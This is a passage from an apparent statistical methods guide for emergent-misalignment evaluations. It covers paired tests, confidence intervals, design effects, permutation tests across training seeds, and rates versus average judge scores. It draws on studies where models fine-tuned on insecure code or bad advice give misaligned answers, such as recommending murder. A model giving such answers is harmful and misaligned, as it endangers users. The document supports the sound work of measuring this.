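If both arms give misaligned answers on s prompts, the unpaired z near zero is roughly (c − b)/√(b + c + 2s). Here that means dividing 8 by √28 instead of √10, so the whole gain from pairing comes from those s prompts. An unpaired test on paired answers tends to miss real differences. *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses* found the same problem in simulations with matched medical data, where methods for independent samples gave intervals that were too wide.

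Statisticians disagree about which form of McNemar's test to use. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The average was 2.0% for the exact test, 3.5% for its mid-p version and 4.3% for the chi-squared test, whose rate never exceeded 5.4%. They advise against ever using the exact test, because it wastes power, and prefer the mid-p version, whose rate stayed below 5% in every scenario. With 300 prompts, a true rate of 1% in both arms and no tendency for the arms to misbehave on the same prompts, the false-positive rates are 1.2% for the exact test, 3.0% for the mid-p version and 4.7% for the chi-squared test. The unpaired counterparts have almost the same rates, so the choice involves the same trade-off.

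### Why pairing stops helping near zero

If arm A has no misaligned answers, no prompt can produce misaligned answers in both arms. Then s and b are both zero, and the discordant pairs are arm B's misaligned answers. For the running example of 4 against 0, the exact p-value is 0.125, almost the same as with Fisher's test. The six-events rule still applies, with discordant pairs in one direction as the events, and matching the prompts provides no advantage.

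Pairing may add little statistical power even when both arms produce some misaligned responses. If every prompt has a 1% chance of triggering misalignment in each arm, an average of 0.03 out of 300 prompts will trigger it in both. If the risk is instead concentrated in 10 of those prompts, each with a 30% chance, the average rises to 0.9, and the number of prompts needed to detect a small difference falls by about 30%.

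Discordant pairs also appear between two runs of the same model. At temperature 1, a model with a 1% misalignment rate would produce about six among 300 prompts. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of test, in which models had to reject flawed items. In one set of 18, Opus 5 rejected 9 on the first run and 8 on the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11. Of the other 7, it must have rejected 4 only on the first run and 3 only on the second, and the exact p-value was 1.

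### Detecting a degraded model

The main case for pairing comes from evaluations where a small change in accuracy matters. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model gets worse when it is optimized to run more efficiently, for example by quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. The paper defines a flip as a question whose score changes between the original and optimized models, and the degradation probability as the chance that a flip goes from right to wrong. The optimized model is worse exactly when this probability exceeds one half, which a one-sided McNemar test can check.

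Their tests on Llama-3.1 8B used 25,282 questions. Rerunning the original model at temperature zero produced 331 flips because of rounding errors, 163 from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right. One quantized version had 2,201 flips, split 1,095 to 1,106, which is no evidence of damage. Another version, with quantized attention and stored context, had 2,283 flips, split 1,241 to 1,042. Its accuracy fell by only 0.79 percentage points, but the paired test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.00002, compared with about 0.04 for an unpaired test on the same accuracies. A rule based on the number of flips could hardly have separated the two quantized versions.

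Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring the pairing typically overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. That figure assumes an accuracy near 50% and that 10% of questions are answered correctly by one arm but not the other. If both arms have 1% misalignment rates and their misaligned answers don't tend to fall on the same prompts, the factor is 1, meaning that ignoring the pairing doesn't overstate the standard error.

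A one-sided test suits a developer who only wants to know whether a new version is worse. The developer must choose this direction before seeing the answers. Five discordant pairs are then enough for significance at the 5% level if the new version is worse in all five (p = 0.031).

They propose three ways to combine results from several benchmarks. The pooled test adds up all the discordant pairs, Fisher's method combines the separate p-values, and the max-drop test checks whether the largest standardized drop could be chance. In their simulations, the pooled test did best when performance fell on every benchmark, and the max-drop test did best when it fell on only one. When misalignment rates are near zero, the pooled test has a much bigger advantage, because a single discordant pair can't produce a small p-value on its own. If five question sets each have one discordant pair, all against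 the new model, the pooled p-value is 0.031, while Fisher's method gives 0.73 and the max-drop test gives 0.97.

They also suggest removing questions that never flip, since these take compute but add no information, but this needs care in misalignment research. They ran the original model ten times at a low temperature and dropped the questions that never flipped, which cut one benchmark nearly in half while keeping 1,662 of the 1,864 flips from the attention experiment. If the original model never misbehaves, however, every prompt looks unlikely to flip, including those on which fine-tuning will cause misalignment. A pilot with a model known to be misaligned would be a better guide to which prompts to keep.

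### How many prompts a paired comparison needs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses a standard formula for the number of prompts that gives 80% power at the 5% level. Let P_b and P_c be the true probabilities of the two kinds of discordant pair. Then

N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [P_b + P_c − (P_b − P_c)²] / (P_b − P_c)².

The answer depends on how often the arms misbehave on the same prompts, as well as on the two rates. For true rates of 1% and 2%:

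| Share of the better arm's misaligned answers on shared prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 2% (chance alone) | 2,300 |
| 50% | 1,560 |
| 100% | 780 |

For rates of 0% and 1%, there can be no shared prompts, and the formula gives 780 whether the design is paired or not.

Kotawala compared five open models on four benchmarks, for a total of 40 comparisons. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. When the two rates are about equal, the expected factor is 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes, and this formula closely matched the data. Accuracies were well away from zero and models tend to get the same questions wrong, so ρ was often above 0.5. It could be much lower for rare misalignment.

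For a finished comparison, Kotawala puts the observed gap into the formula and reports the resolution ratio, q = N/N*. If q is at least 1, the benchmark is large enough to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. In 11 of the 40 comparisons, q was below 1, including all seven with gaps of 2 percentage points or less.

One of those seven came from HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 questions on which Gemma 7B scored 82.5% and Llama 3 8B 82.0%. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions and Llama alone on 249. The chi-squared p-value and the mid-p-value are both 0.049, but the exact p-value is 0.054 and the bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero. Even on a benchmark this large, the chi-squared p-value would have risen to 0.053 if Llama had answered just one of Gemma's 295 questions correctly.

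N* for the HellaSwag pair is 20,255, about twice the size of the benchmark, so q is 0.50. For 4 against 0 among 300 prompts, q is 0.52, and for the example with 1 and 9 discordant pairs, it is 0.83. Kotawala acknowledges that q adds no information beyond the test statistic for a single pair, since q is the squared statistic divided by 2.80². Any result with a p-value of 0.05 has a q of about 0.49.

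### Prompts missing from one arm

McNemar's test uses only prompts with a usable answer from both arms, the same restriction as in the common-item check. If the coherence filter drops one arm's answer, the test loses the whole pair. Losing a pair on which the arms agreed has no effect on the p-value, but losing a discordant pair can change the conclusion. If the filter removed two of the nine prompts on which only arm B misbehaved, the split would be 1 to 7 and the exact p-value would rise from 0.021 to 0.070.

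Medical researchers face the same problem when a patient misses one of two measurements. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* proposes generalized estimating equations, a regression method that can also use the incomplete pairs, but the basic method assumes that the missing answers are a random subset. A filter that removes more answers to risky prompts violates that assumption, so evaluators still need to report, beside the p-value, how many discordant pairs the filter could have hidden.

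### Several answers to each prompt

Many misalignment experiments sample each prompt dozens of times, which leaves no natural way to pair individual answers across arms. Suppose each arm gives 50 answers to one prompt, and 10 are misaligned in one arm and 18 in the other. If the answers were paired in the order they were saved, the exact McNemar p-value would depend on that order. It could be anywhere from 0.008, if all 10 were paired with misaligned answers from the other arm, to 0.18, if none were.

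Pooling repeated answers can also create false certainty. Kübler and colleagues consider the extreme case in which every repetition gives the same answer. Three discordant prompts in one direction give a p-value of 0.25. If each prompt is repeated ten times, pooling gives 30 discordant pairs and a p-value of about two in a billion, even though the repetitions add no new evidence.

Their solution is to average the repetitions first. For each prompt i, the researcher computes the share of misaligned answers in each arm and takes the difference, dᵢ. If the arms behave identically, swapping their labels on any prompt gives an equally likely result, so each dᵢ is as likely to be positive as negative. The sign-flip permutation test tries every combination of signs. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the p-value for n prompts as

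p = (number of sign patterns with |average of ±dᵢ| ≥ |observed average|) / 2ⁿ.

For example, ten prompts with 30 answers each could produce the same totals of 10 and 18 misaligned answers:

| Prompt | Arm A | Arm B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 30 | 7 of 30 | +3 |
| 2 | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 | +2 |
| 3 | 2 of 30 | 3 of 30 | +1 |
| 4 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | +1 |
| 5 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | +1 |
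| 6 to 10 | 0 of 30 each | 0 of 30 each | 0 |

Flipping the sign of a zero difference doesn't change the average, so only the five prompts with nonzero differences affect the result. Their signs can form 2⁵ = 32 patterns. Only the all-positive and all-negative patterns give an average as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

The six-events rule now applies to prompts, because a two-sided sign-flip test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 unless at least six prompts have a nonzero difference, however many answers each prompt gets. If the four misaligned answers in the running example all came from one prompt, the p-value would be 1. With one answer per prompt, the sign-flip test is the same as the exact McNemar test.

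Having few prompts seriously limits how small a permutation test's p-value can be. *Position* used eight prompts with 150 answers each, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. If only five of the prompts ever produce a misaligned answer, the minimum rises to 0.0625. Nadaf treats a permutation test with so few distinct rearrangements as supporting evidence only, and relies mainly on a minimum effect size fixed in advance.

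When many differences are nonzero, there are too many sign patterns to list, so researchers draw random signs instead. The p-value should then be (1 + number of draws at least as extreme)/(1 + number of draws), as in *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), because otherwise it could be zero. Misalignment experiments can often avoid random draws. *evalci* lists all the sign patterns for up to 12 items, so a researcher with nonzero differences on only 8 of 300 prompts can get an exact result by entering just those 8.

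The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Chen and colleagues use to compare models before and after fine-tuning, is a rank-based alternative to the sign-flip test. A large jump on one question affects it less, so the result depends more on whether the rise is consistent across questions.

Both tests assume that the differences are symmetric around zero when the arms are equal, but filtering can break that symmetry. With 50 answers to a prompt in one arm and 10 in the other, a single misaligned answer counts as 2% in the first and 10% in the second. Shuffling the arm labels among the individual answers to each prompt avoids this problem, but it treats those answers as independent and supports conclusions only about these prompts.

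The result of a paired test also depends on the unit of analysis. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, flips whole families of related tasks together because their outcomes are not independent. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) compared two methods using one difference per question, then one per batch of generated answers. One comparison was significant only when tested by batch, so the gap would probably recur with new answers to the same questions, but not necessarily with new questions.

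Another approach is to match answers during sampling, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues described earlier. Many pairs are then identical, including some in which both answers are misaligned. This reduces noise when both arms produce misaligned answers, but if either arm produces none, no pair can contain two.

### An interval for the paired difference

The estimated difference is (c − b)/N, which is 2.67 percentage points in the example with 1 and 9 discordant pairs. Kübler and colleagues derive its variance by giving each prompt a value of 1, −1 or 0. The resulting standard error is

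SE = √( [(b + c)/N − ((c − b)/N)²] / N ),

or 1.04 points, compared with 1.72 for the unpaired formula. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the paired Wald interval.

Newcombe's interval also has a paired version, which accounts for the correlation φ between the arms' outcomes (0.66 here). If x and y are the distances from each arm's measured rate to its Wilson limit, the paired version replaces √(x² + y²) with √(x² − 2φxy + y²). When one arm has no events, φ is undefined, and setting it to zero gives the unpaired interval.

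A third option is Tango's interval, for which *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a formula. It contains every difference that a generalized version of the chi-squared McNemar test does not reject, so it excludes zero exactly when the ordinary test is significant.

| 95% interval, percentage points | 10 against 18, 9 shared | 0 against 4 |
|---|---|---|
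| Wald, unpaired | −0.7 to 6.0 | 0.04 to 2.6 |
| Wald, paired | 0.6 to 4.7 | 0.04 to 2.6 |
| Newcombe, unpaired | −0.8 to 6.3 | −0.2 to 3.4 |
| Newcombe, paired | 0.6 to 5.2 | −0.2 to 3.4 |
| Tango | 0.8 to 5.3 | 0.05 to 3.4 |

In the first column, every paired interval excludes zero and every unpaired one includes it. In the second column, pairing does not change the Wald and Newcombe intervals.

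The p-value and the interval need to come from compatible methods. *evalci* uses the exact McNemar test when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs and reports a bootstrap interval with it. For 4 against 0, the p-value would be 0.125, but the interval would be about 0.3 to 2.7 points, which excludes zero. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* reports the exact test with Newcombe's paired interval, and the two agree for 4 against 0.

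With repeated answers, the usual interval is the average of the dᵢ plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. For the ten prompts above, a t-interval runs from 0.2 to 5.1 points and excludes zero, although the sign-flip p-value is 0.0625. The sign-flip result is safer to rely on here because the t-interval assumes a roughly normal distribution, which fits poorly when half of the differences are zero and the rest are lopsided.

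## Prompts, repeated samples and training runs

An evaluator who asks a model eight questions 50 times each has 400 answers, eight prompts and one training run. Any of these can serve as the sample size, and the right one depends on the claim:

| Unit | Sample size | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 400 | This model misbehaves at this rate on these eight questions |
| Prompts | 8 | This model misbehaves at this rate on similar questions |
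| Training runs | 1 | Fine-tuning on this data produces models that misbehave at this rate |

Counting each answer as a separate observation is correct for the first claim, because the 50 answers to a fixed question are independent draws. A developer who asks every new version of a model the same eight questions can use the ordinary binomial interval, which is slightly too wide when the questions have different rates.

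People usually want to know about more than these eight questions, though. If the claim covers similar questions, the error bar has to account for which eight the evaluator happened to pick. For a claim about the training data, it also has to account for the random seed, because two runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently.

### The design effect

The cost of reusing prompts has a standard formula from survey sampling. Suppose there are k prompts with m answers each, and each answer scores 1 if it is misaligned and 0 if not. Each score has variance σ² = p(1 − p), and two answers to the same prompt have correlation ρ. The total score for one prompt has a variance of mσ² from the individual answers, plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Adding up k independent prompts and dividing by (km)² gives the variance of the misalignment rate:

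Var = σ²/(km) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of answers by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so 400 answers are as informative as about 68 independent ones. Asking the same eight questions more times hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed k/ρ, which is 80 here.

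The correlation ρ equals the variance of the true rates between prompts, divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 if every prompt has the same rate, and 1 if each prompt either always or never produces misaligned answers. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, three of the eight questions had rates of 14 to 30% and the other five averaged 0.5%, which gives a ρ of about 0.17. With 50 answers per question, that would make the 400 answers equivalent to about 42 independent ones.

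### An arm at 5.25%

One of Nadaf's models, fine-tuned on insecure code, gave 21 misaligned answers out of 400, or 5.25%. The Wilson interval, which treats the answers as independent, is 3.5% to 7.9%. Nadaf instead used a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole questions with all their answers, and reported an interval of 0% to 15.25%.

The lower limit of that interval is zero, so many resamples contained no misaligned answers, and very few questions can have produced any. If every question had 50 answers, the only split of the 21 misaligned answers that reproduces both limits is 20 on one question and 1 on another. The model would then have given misaligned answers 40% of the time on one question and about 0.3% of the time on the other seven, so the overall rate of 5.25% is a poor estimate of either.

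With that split, ρ is about 0.37 and the design effect is about 19, so the 400 answers give about as much information as 21 independent ones. A Wilson interval with a sample size of 21 runs from 1% to 23%. It is wider than the bootstrap interval and excludes zero, as it should, because the model has already given misaligned answers.

Nadaf's full experiment covered the original model and two checkpoints from each of six training runs, with 5,200 judged answers to eight distinct questions. Nadaf warns that treating the answers as independent would inflate the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. The inflation would be that large if all answers to a question were identical, but in the arm above it was closer to 19-fold. Nadaf's other experiments had fewer answers per prompt, with 2,100 answers to 83 prompts in one and 670 to 52 in another.

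The choice of unit can also determine whether a result is statistically significant. Nadaf tested whether restricting which weights could change during fine-tuning reduced the model's preference for misaligned continuations. The one-sided p-value was 0.033 with the 195 test items as units and 0.052 with the 75 prompts behind them, even though the estimated effect was larger in the second analysis.

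A result can still be conclusive when each question counts as one observation. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the original experiment with GPT-4o and used the eight questions to compare models trained on secure and insecure code. The gap in average alignment score ranged from 2.1 points, for a question about a husband, to 32.1 points, for the question about the model's one wish. All eight gaps were in the same direction, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The size of the effect is much less certain, with a t-interval over the eight gaps running from 3 to 23 points.

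### Why eight questions are too few to bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap correctly resamples whole questions, but it works poorly with only eight of them. Its standard error is about 6% too small, because it divides the variance between questions by 8 where the unbiased formula divides by 7. It also doesn't account for the uncertainty in a variance estimated from eight values. A t-interval corrects both problems and is about 30% wider.

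Qiu measured how often cluster bootstrap intervals contained the true score in two benchmarks of ability. GSM-Symbolic turns templates of school maths problems into many variants, and SWE-bench Verified takes programming tasks from 12 code repositories. The intervals were meant to contain the true score 95% of the time:

| Benchmark | Sources in the sample | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 50 templates | 97% |
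| GSM-Symbolic | 20 templates | 93% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 10 templates | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 8 repositories | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 repositories | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2 repositories | 53% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 repository | 0% |

Right and wrong answers are both common in these benchmarks. Rare misalignment is harder to measure because the sample may not include any of the questions that elicit it. Suppose one question in ten elicits misaligned answers half the time and the others never do, so the true rate is 5%. A random set of eight questions would include none that elicit misalignment 43% of the time, and the bootstrap interval would then be 0% to 0%. In another 4% of experiments, the interval would lie entirely above 5%, so it would contain the true rate in only about 53% of experiments.

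Nadaf's original model gave 0 misaligned answers out of 400, so it has this interval of 0% to 0%. The zero-count formula puts its true rate on these eight questions at no more than about 0.75%. None of the eight questions drew a misaligned answer, and the same formula applied to questions instead of answers shows that up to 31% of similar questions could still elicit one.

Even a reliable interval would depend on the assumption that the eight questions are a random sample of some larger set. They are not random, because Betley and colleagues selected them for the results the questions gave.

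### More prompts, and what counts as a new one

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fine-tuned models scored badly on the same questions as they had before they were trained to follow instructions. It used sets of 24, 320 and 1,414 questions, with 50 or 100 answers to each question. The average correlation between the earlier and later scores was 0.28 for the 24 questions and 0.30 for the larger sets. The correlation was significant at the 1% level for none of the 16 models tested with 24 questions, six of the seven tested with 320, and three of the five tested with 1,414. It was about as strong in the smallest set as in the others, but 24 questions were too few to establish it for any one model, even with well over a thousand answers.

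Rewording a question adds less information than writing a new one. Nadaf counts a question and its paraphrases as one unit. Qiu found a similar problem in GSM-Symbolic, where templates at different difficulty levels derive from the same original questions. Splitting the templates into pilot and test sets within each level left 28 to 37 original questions with templates in both sets, so the test set was not fully independent of the pilot set.

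Schreiber and Goldstein's benchmark of 240 prompts could have a milder form of this problem. They wrote five to eight prompts for each of eight categories, had a language model generate variations, and kept 30 per category. The 240 prompts therefore came from 40 to 64 human-written ones. If variations of the same original tend to elicit misalignment together, the effective number of prompts is below 240. Publishing which original each prompt came from would let other researchers check this.

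Groups of similar prompts don't always reduce the effective sample size. If an evaluation always includes 30 prompts from each of eight fixed categories, differences between the categories add no sampling error because they are part of what the evaluation measures. Qiu demonstrates this with MATH-500, a set of maths problems sorted by subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and levels varied from sample to sample, but 99% of the time when the mix was fixed.

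### The same training with another seed

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code and repeated this with a second random seed for all but one. Each fine-tuned model gave three answers to each of the 240 prompts, which a judge scored from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the average score was after insecure code than after secure code, with p-values from t-tests on the answers:

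| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |

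The other six models showed no significant difference on any seed. Schreiber and Goldstein say that only the first two models show the effect consistently, and call the next three inconsistent. With a single seed, the study would have found the effect in two models or in five, depending on the seed.

A significant result on one seed and a non-significant result on the other do not prove that the two runs differed. Llama-3.1-70B's result on the first seed missed the significance threshold by 0.001. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1 point, so the 0.95-point gap between its two results could easily be due to chance.

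The Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct results are better evidence that the seed matters. Training on insecure code appeared to make the model worse on one seed and better on the other, and the two results are 2.8 standard errors apart. That gap is striking, but less so because this model was picked out of eleven after seeing the results. If the seed can change the result this much, a p-value based on 720 answers from one run understates the uncertainty about the training method.

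Some apparent differences between runs are only noise in the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but stayed better aligned. The largest advantage they found shrank steadily as they evaluated the runs on more data. The largest of many measured gaps tends to be inflated by noise, so a promising run needs a new evaluation before anyone attributes its advantage to the schedule.

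For claims about language models in general, each base model is one observation. Two of 12 models is 17%, with an exact 95% interval of 2% to 48%. This interval assumes the 12 are a random sample of models.

### Permutation tests with three runs per arm

A permutation test on training runs measures how often a random relabelling of the runs would separate the arms at least as well as the real labels do. It needs no assumption about how rates vary from run to run, but with few runs there are few ways to relabel them. There are C(6, 3) = 20 ways to assign six runs to two arms of three. Even if every run in one arm has a higher rate than every run in the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

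| Runs per arm | Possible splits | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 3 and 5 | 56 | 0.036 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

Extra training runs in only one arm also help, which is useful when the control is easier to train. With ten insecure-code runs and six runs of each control, Betley and colleagues could have reached a p-value as low as about 0.0002.

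Nadaf compared training on insecure code with training on the same code presented as educational material, using three runs of each. At the end of training, the insecure-code runs had 21, 17 and 9 misaligned answers out of 400 each, and the educational runs had 24, 32 and 31. Every educational run had more misaligned answers than any insecure-code run, so a permutation test gives a p-value of 0.1, the lowest two-sided value possible with three runs per group. A z-test on the pooled answers, 47 of 1,200 against 87 of 1,200, gives 0.0004. A t-test on the six rates gives about 0.04, but it assumes that rates are normally distributed across runs, and three runs per group are too few to check that.

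The pooled test is good evidence that these particular models differ on these eight questions, but the evidence that educational framing generally makes this model worse is only suggestive. The two arms ranked in the same order at an earlier checkpoint, but this does not count as a replication because the earlier checkpoints came from the same six runs.

Four runs per arm make significance possible, but when misalignment rates are near zero, each run also needs enough answers. Suppose a defence eliminates misalignment and the undefended models have a true rate of 1%. To reach a p-value of 0.029, all four undefended runs must produce at least one misaligned answer. The chance of that is 82% with 300 answers per run and 16% with 100. If one of the four produces none, the p-value rises to 0.14.

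Estimating a p-value from random relabellings can hide the smallest value an exact test can give. In a separate test comparing internal features of a model, Nadaf had four subspaces of each type, which can be split in only 70 ways. An exact one-sided p-value therefore could not be below 1/70, or about 0.0143, but the reported values were 0.0149 and 0.0089. Nadaf points out that the smaller value came from estimating the probability with random draws.

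### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the variation between answers, prompts and runs together, so the researcher does not have to choose a single unit. For misaligned answers, a typical version is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β · arm + u(prompt) + v(prompt) · arm + w(run).

Here p is the chance of a misaligned answer, "arm" is 0 for one arm and 1 for the other, and β is the average difference between the arms. The term u allows some prompts to produce more misalignment than others in both arms, v allows the difference between the arms to vary by prompt, and w allows repeated runs of the same training to differ. The model treats u, v and w as draws from bell curves and estimates the width of each.

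The same fitted statistical model can then support different claims. Holding the prompts and runs fixed gives an interval for the misalignment rate of these models on these questions. Drawing new prompts from the fitted distribution extends the claim to similar prompts, and drawing new runs extends it to the training method. The statistical model also handles unequal numbers of answers per prompt, which often result from coherence filtering.

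If one arm has no misaligned answers, the best-fitting β in a hierarchical model is infinite, so the fit needs a Bayesian prior. The upper limit then depends on that prior as heavily as it does with the beta priors. The prior on the width of w also matters, because three runs per arm give little information about that width.

α and β describe a typical prompt, whose misalignment rate can be very different from the average across prompts. If prompts are centered on −6 with a standard deviation of 3 on the model's scale, the median prompt has a misalignment rate of 0.25%, but the average rate is about 4%. Researchers should therefore convert the fitted model back into average rates before reporting a difference.

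A simpler way to combine the levels is to estimate the variation between runs from related experiments. Resampling prompts can't measure this variation because it leaves the trained models unchanged. Nadaf ran experiments on mixing training data from several domains, where some conditions had two or three runs and others only one. He estimated the variation between runs from the repeated conditions and added it to the intervals for all conditions. This assumes that the conditions with one run would vary as much as the others, which is more reasonable than assuming that they would not vary at all.

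### Dividing a fixed budget

For a claim about similar prompts, a fixed number of answers goes furthest when they are spread over as many prompts as possible. The design effect gives the effective sample size for 400 answers:

| Prompts × answers each | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 50 | 68 | 21 |
| 40 × 10 | 211 | 92 |
| 100 × 4 | 308 | 190 |
| 400 × 1 | 400 | 400 |

Qiu tested the same trade-off on GSM-Symbolic, using 100 problems in total. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Differences between templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation, so going from five to ten problems per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

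The simple formula underestimated the loss of precision. With ρ estimated from pilot data at 0.74, it predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.77, but the measured factor was 3.52. The sample of 100 templates used up much of the available pool, which made it more precise than the formula assumes. Correcting for the finite pool raised the prediction to 3.49. Evaluators who draw most of their prompts from a small benchmark need the same correction.

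On SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same repository had a correlation (ρ) of only about 0.04, but concentrating 40 tasks in two repositories still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Since ρ can differ this much, an evaluator has to estimate it for the prompts and models in question. Results from earlier models can be used for this estimate. On SWE-bench, three earlier submissions predicted the loss of precision for a typical new submission almost as well as ten did, though individual submissions varied.

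Qiu also used the pilot to correct intervals after an evaluation, multiplying their width by the square root of the design effect. In the concentrated samples, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for accuracy on single attempts. The correction failed for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, with coverage as low as 76%. How well it would work for rare misalignment is therefore uncertain, since that measure is also very different from an ordinary average score. A pilot can't estimate ρ if none of its answers are misaligned.

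Using one answer per prompt assumes that new prompts are free. If writing and checking a prompt costs c times as much as sampling and judging an answer, the most efficient number of answers per prompt is

m = √( c · (1 − ρ)/ρ ).

For c = 20, that is about 13 answers when ρ = 0.1 and about 6 when ρ = 0.37, both far below 50. A few answers per prompt are also useful because, with only one, the evaluator can't estimate ρ or tell whether a prompt elicits misalignment regularly or did so once by chance.

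The same reasoning applies to training runs. The misalignment rates of Nadaf's three insecure-code runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, whereas sampling noise in the answers alone would produce about 1.0. The difference implies a standard deviation between runs of roughly 1.2 points, although three runs give only a crude estimate. With that much variation, an average rate on these eight questions estimated from 1,200 answers would have a standard error of 1.3 points if the answers all came from one run, 0.9 if they were spread over three runs, and 0.7 if they were spread over ten. With only one run, the standard error could not fall below 1.2 points, however many answers were sampled.

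## Rates, average scores and the number of tests

A misalignment rate records only whether each of the judge's scores fell below the cut-off, while an average uses the full scores. Researchers disagree about which to test, and running both tests gives a higher chance of a false positive than running one.

### What each measure can miss

The argument for the rate is that it counts the behaviour people worry about. If a model recommends murder once in 300 answers, the rate includes that answer as 1 of 300, whereas it lowers the average score by only a fraction of a point.

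The argument for comparing average scores is that it has more statistical power. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the original experiment with GPT-4o, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 7.5% of the time, and the model trained on secure code did so 0.2% of the time. The average scores differed by 0.78 standard deviations. A test of the averages needs about 26 answers from each model to detect a difference of that size 80% of the time, while a test of the rates needs about 105 to detect the difference in rates equally often.

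That advantage exists because insecure code lowered many scores, including those of answers that stayed above the cut-off. The two invented cases below, with 300 answers per arm, show how each measure can fail:

| | Change of tone | Rare severe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in arm A | 150 at 90, 150 at 100 | 150 at 70, 150 at 100 |
| Scores in arm B | 210 at 90, 90 at 100 | 6 at 0, 132 at 70, 162 at 100 |
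| Average, A and B | 95.0 and 93.0 | 85.0 and 84.8 |
| Misaligned, A and B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 6 |
| p-value, averages (z-test) | below 0.000001 | 0.89 |
| p-value, rates (Fisher) | 1.00 | 0.030 |

In the first case, arm B's answers are slightly blunter, and a comparison of average scores detects this with near certainty, although neither model gave a misaligned answer. In the second case, six answers get the worst possible score, but the average hardly changes because a few other answers are friendlier.

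A small fall in the average score can still be an early warning, because the average can fall before the rate of misaligned answers rises. In Nadaf's steering experiment, the weakest push in the reckless direction produced no misaligned answers in 700, and the average was 94.0, compared with 95.0 for a random push of the same size. At the next strength, the average was 90.9 and the rate was 0.3%. Three strengths later, the rate was 45.4%.

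The measures can also rank models differently. In another of Nadaf's experiments, models trained on bad medical advice and on bad sports advice had almost the same misalignment rate (14.9% and 15.2%), but their average scores were 65.1 and 55.6.

Schreiber and Goldstein checked whether the choice of measure changed their conclusions. They compared secure and insecure training in 23 pairs of models, once by average score and once by the share of answers scoring below 3 out of 10. The effect was significant in the same seven pairs by both measures. The correlation between model size and the effect was somewhat stronger with the rate (0.76) than with the average (0.67), so the average wasn't more sensitive for every purpose. This is good evidence that the choice matters little when effects are large, but weaker evidence that it matters little when two arms differ by four answers.

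The rate seems the better main measure for claims about how often a model misbehaves, because the average can fall significantly without any misbehaviour. The average works well as a second measure. If the average changes but the rate does not, someone should read the answers whose scores fell.

### A judge that uses ten scores

Nadaf came to prefer the average for a different reason. The judge used ten different alignment scores, but it gave more than four fifths of the misaligned models' 2,100 answers either a 20 or a 30. A 20 counts as misaligned but a 30 does not, so if the judge gave 5% of the answers a 30 instead of a 20, the misalignment rate would fall by 5 percentage points, while the average would rise by half a point.

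A simulation based on the scores this judge had given supported the choice. Confidence intervals for the change in the average contained the true value as often as they should, while the rate was more fragile. But those scores came from models with a misalignment rate of 27.7%. In an arm with a rate near zero, most answers score far above the cut-off, and the fragility comes from a handful of answers that score 20 or 30. Listing the score of every answer below 50 shows how many labels could easily have been different.

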